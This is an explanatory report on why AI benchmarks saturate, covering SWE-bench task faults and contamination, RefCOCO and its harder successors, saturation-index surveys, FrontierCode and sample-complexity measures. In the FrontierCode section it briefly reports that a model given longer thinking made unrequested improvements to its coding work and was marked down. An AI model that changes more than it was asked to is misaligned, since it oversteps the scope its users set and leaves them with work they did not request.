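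The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault, affecting 35.5%, was that the tests required details the task had never specified. For example, one task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

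Those percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set. If all of them were impossible, the ceiling would be about 84%, only three points above the record. But a model can pass such a task if it has seen the solution before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted, evidently learned from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

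OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer set with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that reversal to 8 July 2026. Another audit, described on the forum LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

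The share of faulty tasks gives only a rough idea of the highest possible score. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score 80%. But some faulty tasks are too lenient, and their tests let incomplete fixes through. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

### RefCOCO: large, easy and partly mislabelled

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg test language grounding in photographs. A model reads an expression such as "far left person" and draws a box around the object it describes. The answer counts as correct if the model's box and the reference box overlap on more than half of the total area they cover together.

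*LaMER* (2026) describes how the datasets were collected. For RefCOCO, one player in an online game described an object and a second player had to find it. RefCOCO+ used the same game but banned location words such as "left". For RefCOCOg, crowdworkers wrote descriptions without a partner, and these average 8.4 words, compared with 3.5 in RefCOCO.

The three datasets contain 142,210, 141,564 and 95,010 expressions, according to *One for All* (2022), but most of these are for training. RefCOCO, for example, has 120,624 for training, 10,834 for validation and 10,752 for testing.

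By 2024 the best models had little room to improve on RefCOCO. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, report that CogVLM-Grounding scored 92.4% and ONE-PEACE 92.2% on its validation and test expressions combined. They also checked the validation and test expressions by hand and found labelling errors in 14% of those in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg, including typos, badly drawn boxes and expressions that did not match their object.

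CogVLM and ONE-PEACE both scored well above 86% on RefCOCO, even though 14% of its examples were faulty. Removing those examples raised CogVLM's score by only 2.1 points, to 94.6%, which implies that it had answered about 79% of them correctly. A model can often still match the labeled box when the description has a typo or the box is slightly misplaced. Removing the faulty examples also did little to separate the models, widening the gap between them from 0.3 points to 0.5. RefCOCO's main problem was that its questions were too easy for both models.

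Chen and colleagues then built a harder test, Ref-L4. It has 45,341 expressions, averaging 24.2 words, and covers 365 object categories, compared with 71 in RefCOCO. CogVLM scored 81.7% and ONE-PEACE 70.8%, a gap of 10.9 points. Almost all of that gap comes from small objects, those less than 128 pixels across, of which CogVLM found 75% and ONE-PEACE 22%. On large objects ONE-PEACE was ahead, by 83.8% to 77.9%.

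### Harder expressions and better distractors

*RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses more crowded pictures and less direct descriptions. Every picture contains at least five objects, and the target often occupies a small part of it. The benchmark divides its 6,000 expressions equally among six tasks. Three rely on visible cues, such as an object's colour or position. The other three require the model to follow a relation between several objects, recognise an object from a description that does not name it, or notice that the described object is absent.

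The table gives scores for six models. The RefBench-PRO column leaves out the task with absent objects.

| Model | Average of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg | Ref-L4 | RefBench-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1-3B | 86.2% | 82.6% | 54.4% |
| Grounding DINO L | 86.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.7% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 89.0% | 81.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.9% | 81.7% | 71.4% |
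| Ovis2.5-9B | 90.1% | 90.3% | 61.7% |

The six models score within 4 points of each other on the old datasets but span 34 points on RefBench-PRO. Grounding DINO and Qwen2.5-VL differ by 0.1 points on the old datasets and 20 on RefBench-PRO. Ref-L4 has more than seven times as many expressions as RefBench-PRO, yet four of the six models score between 81% and 83% on it.

Some of the spread on RefBench-PRO comes from stricter scoring. The benchmark averages accuracy over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so a model loses points for drawing a loose box around the right object. Chen and colleagues reported that two versions of SPHINX scored 74.8% and 74.5% on Ref-L4 under the usual rule, but 50.1% and 58.1% under the averaged one. A wide gap on RefBench-PRO may therefore partly reflect how precisely models draw boxes rather than how well they understand the expressions.

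In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) report results under the usual rule, which avoids this problem. They noticed that many RefCOCO expressions contain more detail than the model needs to find the object. Qwen2.5-VL-72B still found 82.8% of the objects in RefCOCO when they scrambled the words of each expression, and 35.1% when they replaced every expression with "the one".

Ref-Adv's 5,000 cases use pictures with at least three objects of the target's kind. The average number of distractors is about four, as in RefCOCO, but at least one has to fit part of the description. GPT-4o picked the most similar pair of objects, listed what distinguished them and wrote a description with just enough detail to identify one. People wrote some of the other descriptions. Three annotators had to agree that a description was correct and that the picture contained a hard distractor, and only 18.7%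 of the machine-written descriptions passed.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL-3-14B scored 92.7% and 92.0% on RefCOCO. On Ref-Adv, using step-by-step reasoning, they scored 58.3% and 52.3%. If the cases are independent, the 6-point gap on Ref-Adv is about six standard errors, while the 0.7-point gap on RefCOCO would be less than three, even if the scores came from all 21,586 validation and test expressions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the gap on Ref-Adv was 3.6 points.

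However, harder questions do not guarantee a ranking. On the 1,142 public cases of Ref-Adv, four Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion to 397 billion parameters scored between 66.7% and 68.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the models are tied well below 100%, which looks like stagnation.

RefCOCO is still informative for weaker systems. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (Wu, Bolucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no training data for this task and scored 66.8% on RefCOCO's validation set. At that level, each question provides much more information than it does for a model scoring above 90%.

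### Do larger tests help through their rare hard questions?

One could object that a large test will contain some hard questions, and that these will separate strong models even if the rest do not. Each question's information adds to the test's total, so extra sound questions never reduce it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that a 400-question test will usually carry much more information than a 50-question one, even if its questions are individually no better. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that in three safety benchmarks, a small number of highly discriminating questions carried most of the information, while the vast majority carried little.

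The objection is correct, but finding hard questions this way requires a very large benchmark. Suppose one question in a hundred is well matched to the two models that are half a unit of ability apart, and they get the others right 99.9% of the time. Detecting the gap with 80% power then takes about 18,000 questions, of which 180 are well matched. A designer who could pick out well-matched questions in advance would need 250 in total.

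If some questions are faulty, the test must be even larger. Suppose 3.3% of the questions are so ambiguous that each model's result on them is a coin flip. Among 18,000 questions, about 600 would be ambiguous, more than three times the number of well-matched ones. The extra noise would reduce the gap from 2.8 standard errors to 1.5, and restoring the original statistical power would take about 62,000 questions. A larger test is therefore most likely to help where a program can easily generate varied questions along with their correct answers.

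A benchmark's source data also has to contain hard cases. The smallest object in RefCOCO's validation and test sets is 105 pixels across, whereas Ref-L4 includes objects as small as 30 pixels. Writing more expressions for the objects in RefCOCO would therefore have revealed almost nothing about ONE-PEACE's trouble with small objects.

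## How common saturation is, and whether size predicts it

Researchers looked into many of the tests described so far, such as RefCOCO and SWE-bench Verified, because something seemed wrong with them. Two surveys, from 2022 and 2026, cover enough benchmarks to give an idea of how common saturation is. Only the 2026 survey also examines whether larger tests are less likely to saturate.

### The picture in 2022

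Ott and colleagues collected 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public collection of published results. Only 1,935 of these (51%) had results from three or more dates. The rest had too few reported scores to show whether progress had stopped.

They then looked at how the record score on each benchmark had changed over time, using only curves with at least five entries spread over a year or more. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (a benchmark with several metrics can have several curves). A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into three groups by shape. In 460 curves, the record kept rising. In 378, it came close to its final level early and then barely moved. In the other 241, it stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

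About a third of the curves therefore looked saturated or stagnant, and more than a fifth had looked that way before a new method improved the best result, so a flat record is weak evidence that a benchmark is finished. The shape of a curve also doesn't show whether the best models are tied, because the classification ignores measurement noise and the number of test questions. The shape can also change over time. Ott and colleagues used ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as their example of steady growth, but four years later Akhtar and colleagues mention it as a test on which most new models score near the ceiling.

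### Sixty benchmarks and one index

Akhtar and colleagues measured ties directly. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, used to present their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. A search of 186 widely cited papers added only two more. They then added benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones, to reach a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each.

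Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 10% of language datasets had appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. The 60 benchmarks come mostly from that top end, so the results don't necessarily apply to the thousands of benchmarks that few people use.

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues calculated

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

where $s_1$ is the best score on the leaderboard, $s_5$ is the fifth best and $SE_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The saturation index, $S$, is 1 if the five models have identical scores and falls towards 0 as the spread grows relative to the noise. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a spread of 0.6 standard errors.

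Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more.

This count includes stagnation as well as saturation, because the index can be high even when the models do badly. LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, one of the highest, although the top models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe that as stagnation rather than a solved task. "Nearly half are saturated" therefore means that the five best models score close together on nearly half of the benchmarks.

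### Age, secrecy and format

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to have a high index. The share at 0.7 or above was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself. However, age and test-set size have the two most consistent effects in a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant.

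Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because developers keep tuning their models to the same tests. But they could not isolate the cause, and the properties listed for the regression do not include difficulty. Age may simply reflect how much models have improved since the questions were written. The best score on the MATH benchmark in the original 2021 paper was 6.9%. On MATH-500, a 500-question subset, the top five models in the survey scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

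A benchmark's fame seemed to matter less. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant after adjusting for age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference.

Several popular remedies for saturation showed no reliable effect. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended questions did about as well as the 28 with multiple choice, and the 14 built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46. Private test sets, which developers cannot see or train on, did no better than public ones.

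The result on private tests is very weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks are private. Suppose none of those four had reached 0.7, so that all 29 highly saturated benchmarks were public. If privacy made no difference, chance would still produce that pattern about 6% of the time, which is too often to pass the usual 5% test. Akhtar and colleagues made better use of the data by comparing the exact index values, but four benchmarks are too few to rule out even a large benefit from keeping a test private.

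Expert-written benchmarks did seem to last longer than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In July 2026, however, Anthropic listed its Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 97.5% each on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. On the second version, Opus 5 scored 90.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. They were far apart only on the third, where Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

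### Test-set size is part of the index

Larger tests had lower saturation indices, and the regression showed the same pattern. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for finer measurement, for instance through larger test sets. But the regression partly relies on the number of questions, $n$, to predict an index that is itself calculated using $n$.

To see how much this matters, take the usual formula for the standard error but replace $n$ with $n^{\alpha}$, as Akhtar and colleagues do. The index becomes

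$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{n^{\alpha}\,(s_1-s_5)^2}{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}\right)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88%. The squared gap is 0.0016, and the denominator is 0.0736 + 0.1056 = 0.1792. With 200 questions, $\sqrt{n}$ is 14.1 and the index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{14.1 \times 0.0016}{0.1792}\right) \approx 0.88$$

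With 10,000 questions, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100 and the index is 0.41. The benchmark has gone from high to moderate saturation, although no model's score has changed. In general, quadrupling the number of questions without changing the scores squares the index.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full $n$ would give the largest tests tiny standard errors and "artificially low saturation estimates". In the example, the full $n$ would give an index of 0.17 for 200 questions and about $10^{-39}$ for 10,000.

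But a small standard error on a large test isn't artificial if the questions are independent. When questions share a source, counting them as fewer is reasonable, but taking the square root can reduce the number far too much. DROP's 9,622 questions would count as 98, though they were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

This makes the 29 hard to interpret. On a test of 10,000 questions with accuracy near 90%, the first- and fifth-place models can be 2.5 points apart and the index can still be 0.7. By the ordinary formula, that gap is about six standard errors, which is too large to call a tie.

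The next table shows the index recalculated for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. The $\sqrt{n}$ column contains their own values.

| Benchmark | Questions (n) | Spread, first to fifth | S without n | S with √n | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
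| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.98 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.97 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

The five benchmarks are in the same order in every column, but all five look saturated without $n$ and only LiveBench does with the full $n$. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test in the "high saturation" group, the first- and fifth-place models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart.

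Using the full $n$ also has a problem. The index compares the highest of five scores with the lowest, and chance alone spreads scores out. If five models were equally good and their random errors were independent, the best and worst scores would still be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average. With the full $n$, that gives an index of about 0.07, so the benchmark would appear to have low saturation even though the models were tied. A fair comparison of the highest and lowest of five scores needs a cutoff of about 2.7 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, and LiveCodeBench barely passes it.

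### The robustness checks

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices mattered by recalculating the index with other values of $\alpha$, and with the top three models instead of the top five. They compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if two versions put the benchmarks in the same order. The last column gives the share of benchmarks that stayed in the same one of five bands, from very low to very high.

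| Change to the index | Rank correlation | Same band |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| No n (α = 0) instead of √n | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full n (α = 1) instead of √n | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Leaving out $n$ keeps the benchmarks in a fairly similar order but moves most of them to a different saturation band. It can only raise an index, so the 14 benchmarks already in the top band must have stayed there. Only 14 of the 60 benchmarks (23.3%) kept their band, so the other 46 all changed. Without $n$, a best model at 90% would have to lead the fifth-best by about 35 points to bring the index below 0.7, so almost any benchmark would count as highly saturated.

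When the full $n$ replaces the square root, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each fall by three bands and TruthfulQA falls by two. Akhtar and colleagues write that most changes were between neighbouring bands, but that isn't true of the five illustrated benchmarks under this replacement.

The version without $n$ was also the obvious way to test the size finding. If larger benchmarks still had a lower index, their top models would really be further apart in score. But Akhtar and colleagues used that version only for the comparison in the table, not for the regression. Their regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index among the 60 benchmarks, and an unknown part of that comes from having $n$ on both sides of the equation.

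The high rank correlations suggest that the spread between models' scores matters more for a benchmark's rank than the number of questions, $n$. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, has five times as many questions as MATH-500. If it had only 500 questions and the scores stayed the same, its index would rise from 0.22 to 0.51, still far below MATH-500's 0.92, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models' scores.

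### Which claims about size survive

The standard-error formula already implies that larger tests measure a given gap more precisely. The survey could have added evidence that the best models score further apart on larger tests, but it doesn't establish this.

Akhtar and colleagues found that the index is lower on larger tests, which hints that the leading models are not all equally good. If they were, the spread between their scores would come from luck and would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The index, which discounts the number of questions, would then rise slightly on larger tests, from about 0.83 with 200 questions to 0.97 with 10,000 if the errors are independent. At least some of the larger tests therefore probably pick up real differences, but this doesn't show whether adding questions to a saturated test would help.

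Enlarging test sets is still good advice when the top models differ by a few points and their error bars overlap. The survey has no evidence on training-set size because it covered only the number of evaluation examples.

### A tie at 53%

FrontierCode tests coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs by themselves. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source software projects wrote the tasks and the grading rules, and each task took more than 40 hours of work. A solution gets zero if it has a fault that would make the maintainer reject it, and otherwise earns partial credit for tests, style and similar qualities. Cognition, the company that made the benchmark, keeps the tasks private.

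According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main score on version 1.1 of the benchmark averages results on the 100 hardest of the 150 tasks, with five runs per task. In July 2026, Anthropic reported main scores of 53.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5, on a test that Cognition ran and scored. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5%.

With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score near 53% can be as large as 5 points. Partial credit and repeated runs reduce it, but it stays far above 0.1 points. Even if the two models' results on a single task typically differed by only 10 points, which is very optimistic, detecting a true gap of 0.1 points with 80% power would take about 78,500 tasks, or more than three million hours of maintainers' work.

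By October the best score on the same test had reached only 54.6%, and five of the highest published scores lay between 50.9% and 54.6%. This looks like stagnation, because the models in principle had plenty of room to improve. If we treat the scores as simple shares of right answers, the saturation index for those five is 0.97 with $\sqrt{n}$ and 0.76 with the full $n$, so the conclusion here is the same with either exponent.

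The practical ceiling is unknown, though, and the scores may reflect something other than coding ability. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did worse when set to think longer, because it made unrequested improvements and the grader took off points for them. A short instruction to stick to the task recovered most of the loss, but the official evaluation does not include that instruction.

Cognition then released a harder version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on both.

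| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In version 2.0, the spread of scores grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 132 tasks in its edition of version 2.0. With the old scores, increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 132 would have lowered the saturation index (with $\sqrt{n}$) only from 0.90 to 0.89. The new scores lower it to 0.30, so the number of tasks explains almost none of the change. Harder problems may not explain all the rest, because version 2.0 also has stricter grading rules and a wider range of tasks.

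The same thing happened on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical jobs done by typing commands. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), six models score between 88.3% and 92.8% on version 2.1 and between 20.3% and 57.9% on version 4. SWE-2 drops from first on version 2.1 to fourth on version 4. Version 4.1 has only 66 tasks in the edition that Artificial Analysis uses.

Neither new version shows which model is best. The top two models are 2.7 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0 and 2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, and both benchmarks have so few tasks that either lead could easily be luck.

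## Measuring how much data a model needs instead of how well it scores

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench separated models again by using harder tasks. When models learn from a benchmark's own training data, its designer can instead set a target score in advance and measure how many examples each model needs to reach it. Two models that both reach 99% may need very different amounts of data.

The earlier two-model example, where the error is $k/(N+k)$, shows why this helps. Solving for N gives the number of examples a model needs to bring its error down to a target $\varepsilon$:

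$$N_\varepsilon = \frac{k(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

To reach 1% error, A ($k$ = 1,000) needs 99,000 examples and B ($k$ = 4,000) needs 396,000. B needs four times as many examples as A at any other target error too. The gap between their scores, however, shrinks to 0.3 points at a million examples. Real learning curves are less regular, so the ratio varies with the target, but it doesn't disappear when the benchmark supplies plenty of data.

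### How BabyAI's designers estimated it

BabyAI suits this approach because its programs can produce as much data as anyone wants. Its small language allows about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ different instructions, and the hand-written program can demonstrate any mission. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues look for the smallest number of demonstrations a model needs to solve a level, which they define as completing at least 99% of its missions. Earlier work on bAbI instead measured how well models did on generated datasets of a fixed size.

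The obvious method is to train the model fully on many different amounts of data, several times each, but that would take far too much computing. They used a shortcut:

1. Train three models on a million demonstrations each and note how many training steps each takes to pass 99%. The average, T, is the normal training time for the level.
2. Train one model at each of a series of sizes, from clearly too few demonstrations to more than enough. Each size is about 15% larger than the one before, so five steps double the data.
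3. Stop looking after 2T training steps. Up to that point, test the model regularly on 512 missions, average the last ten tests, and keep the best average.
4. Discard the sizes where the result was below 95% and fit a Gaussian process to the rest.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that does not assume a formula for the curve. It treats many smooth curves as possible and gives more weight to those that pass close to the measurements. In this case the measured success rate, in per cent, is

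$$s(N) = 99 + \sigma f(\log_2 N) + \text{noise}$$

where $f$ is the unknown smooth curve and $\sigma$ sets how far it strays from 99. From the fitted curves, the researchers calculated how likely the success rate is to cross 99% between any two neighbouring sizes. They reported a 99% credible interval, a range that contains the crossing point with 99% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

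The number of test questions still matters. At a true success rate of 99%, one test on 512 missions has a standard error of 0.44 points, almost half of the 1% error rate being measured. On the flat part of the example curve, the error rate is inversely proportional to N, so if we misjudged it by 44%, our estimate of the data requirement would be off by roughly as much. Averaging ten tests reduces the standard error to about 0.14 points.

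The table shows the results for six levels. The last column is for reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets no demonstrations and learns by trial and error from a reward for each completed mission.

| Level | Task | Success with 1,000,000 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for 99% | Trial-and-error episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Red ball among grey boxes | 100% | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
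| GoToRedBall | Red ball among objects of any colour | 100% | 49,700–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| GoToLocal | Go to a named object | 99.8% | 148,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by its position | 99.4% | 204,000–241,000 | 1,447,000–1,643,000 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 99.2% | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |
| GoTo | Go to a named object in a maze of rooms | 99.4% | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–1,964,000 |

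Success rates on these levels after training on a million demonstrations differ by at most 0.8 points, or four missions out of 512, but the number of demonstrations needed to learn each level differs by a factor of about 36. When objects of any colour replaced the grey boxes, the model needed more than five times as many demonstrations to learn the red ball task, although it completed every test mission on both levels.

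The approach also distinguishes learning methods that reach the same score. On the red-ball level, trial and error took about five times as many episodes as imitation took demonstrations.

This measure can't separate two models that both fail to reach the target, though, just as a test that is too hard for both might not. With a million demonstrations, the model reached 99% on eleven of the 19 levels. On the other eight, including the last level at 77%, it needs more than a million, if it can reach 99% at all.

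### Pretraining and the choice of teacher

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also trained the model on an easier level first. After pretraining on GoToLocal, it needed 71,000–89,000 demonstrations to solve PickupLoc, compared with 204,000–241,000 without pretraining. The requirement for GoTo fell from 341,000–409,000 to 183,000–216,000. But pretraining on a maze level without distracting objects raised the GoTo requirement to 444,000–602,000.

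The reduction looks less impressive if the count includes the demonstrations used for pretraining as well as those for the target level. Solving GoToLocal, the first level, takes 148,000–193,000 demonstrations. If pretraining used that many, the model needed about 250,000 in total to learn PickupLoc, slightly more than if it had started with PickupLoc.

The teacher also made a large difference. To solve GoToRedBallGrey, the model needed 8,400–12,400 demonstrations from the hand-written program, but only 1,500–2,100 from a network that had already learned the level by trial and error. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the network was easier to imitate because it had the same design as the model. Choosing which missions to demonstrate helped about as much. When the hand-written program mainly demonstrated missions that the model had just failed, 1,700–1,900 demonstrations were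 enough.

How much data a model needs depends on its teacher and training method as well as on the model itself. A fair comparison of two models requires the same teacher for both, though that teacher may still suit one of them better.

### BabyAI 1.1 and the cost of the method

The 2018 experiments used between 20 and 50 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, and the preliminary work took at least as much computing. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three minor changes to the network, including one to how it represents the objects in view. With a million demonstrations, the new network solved 15 of the 19 levels and raised the score on the last level from 77% to 90.4%. The score on one hard level fell from 87.2% to 84.0%, but that is within the noise of a single training run and 512 test missions. The new network completed every test mission on 14 levels,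 so those scores could not show further improvement.

Hui and colleagues wanted to repeat the Gaussian-process estimate but found that a sufficiently precise answer would take "an infeasibly large number of training runs". They instead trained the networks ten times at each of a few fixed sizes.

| Demonstrations (N) | GoToRedBall, old network | GoToRedBall, new network | PutNextLocal, old network | PutNextLocal, new network |
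|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 89.6% | 99.3% | 22.3% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 93.1% | 99.8% | 39.1% | 24.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.2% | 100% | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 100% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| 500,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

Even this rough version reveals a difference between the two networks that is hard to see when both are trained on one large dataset. With 500,000 demonstrations, they are 0.1 points apart on the red-ball level. But the new network passes 99% with 5,000 demonstrations or fewer, while the old one needs somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000.

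Which model needs less data can depend on the target score. On PutNextLocal, the old network needs less data to reach 30% success, because it gets there by 10,000 demonstrations and the new one does not, but the new network needs less to reach 99%. Fixing the score therefore replaces one arbitrary choice, the size of the training set, with another, the target. The target is usually easier to justify, since people who want to use a model often know how reliable it has to be.

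Training settings can also change how much data a model needs. One version of the network, which received the grid as an image, failed to learn PutNextLocal by trial and error at the standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). At half that rate, it solved the level after about 1.3 million episodes. Results can also change when an experiment is repeated. Hui and colleagues retrained the old network by trial and error, apparently with the 2018 settings, and on four of the six levels the average number of episodes needed was above the 99% confidence interval reported in 2018. On GoToLocal, the average was 1.31 million episodes, while the 2018 interval was 0.90–1.11 million.

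### Sample complexity and description length

The general theory comes from work on the related problem of evaluating representations. A representation is a transformed version of the input, such as the numbers a pretrained network produces when it processes a photograph. To judge whether a representation is useful, researchers train a small predictor on it. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) argue that the best representation is the one that lets a predictor learn the task most efficiently.

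They measure performance by the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. A confident correct answer costs little (0.01 at $p$ = 99%), and a coin flip costs 0.69. Let $L(N)$ be the average loss after training on N examples. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the smallest training set that brings the loss down to the target:

$$N_\varepsilon = \min\{N : L(N) \le \varepsilon\}$$

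BabyAI's measure has the same form but uses a 1% failure rate instead of the loss. An ordinary benchmark measures the height of the learning curve at a chosen N, while sample complexity is the N at which the curve reaches a chosen height.

Scoring by description length is an older way to reward fast learning. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of pictures, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as short a message as possible. Both start with the same untrained predictor. A label that the predictor considers likely takes little space to send, with a cost equal to the loss. After each label, both sides retrain their predictors on all the labels sent so far and move on to the next picture. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses along the way:

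$$\text{description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(i)$$

A model that learns quickly makes the message short, but the message's length still depends on N, the number of examples. If some labels can't be predicted with certainty, every further example adds to the message, however well the model has learned the task, so its length grows without limit.

Whitney and colleagues therefore propose the surplus description length, which adds up only the part of the loss above the target:

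$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon)$$

Once the loss has fallen to $\varepsilon$ for good, further examples add nothing to the surplus. In the two-model example, with the error rate in place of the loss and a target of 1%, the surplus is about 3,600 for A and 14,500 for B. This is how many mistakes beyond a 1% rate each model would make if it had to answer every training example before learning from it. Surplus description length depends on the whole learning curve up to the target, so it can separate two models that reach the target at the same N if one had a much lower loss before that point.

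An invented example shows how a score at one training set size can mislead. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. One representation is the label with 10% of its values flipped. A predictor using it is right 90% of the time from the start and can never do better. The other representation is the raw string. It is almost useless with 50 examples, but soon after 100 a predictor can find the secret positions with simple algebra and reach 100% accuracy. The first representation would therefore score higher on a benchmark with 50 training examples, and the second would score higher on one with 150.

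The same thing happened on real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of the MNIST digits.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on small photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder (a network trained to compress the digits) | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

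With 60 examples, the autoencoder looks best, and it also ranks first by description length. With the larger set, it has the highest loss of the three representations. Sample complexity avoids the early mistake because, with 60 examples, its value is "more than 60" for all three, so the researcher knows to collect more data before choosing.

A second experiment used different layers of ELMo, a pretrained language network, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. With all 474,838 examples, two layers had nearly equal losses of 0.08 and 0.09. One had reached the target loss of 0.1 with 237,967 examples, and the other only with the full set. The smaller number is almost exactly half the larger, so these were probably just the sizes tested, and the true ratio between the amounts of data the two layers need could be well above or below two.

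Whitney and colleagues suggest two ways to set the target loss $\varepsilon$. A company can take it from the specification of its product. Researchers can train a large model on the full dataset in its raw form and use that model's loss, which guarantees the target is achievable. If the target is lower than any model can reach, the data requirement is infinite.

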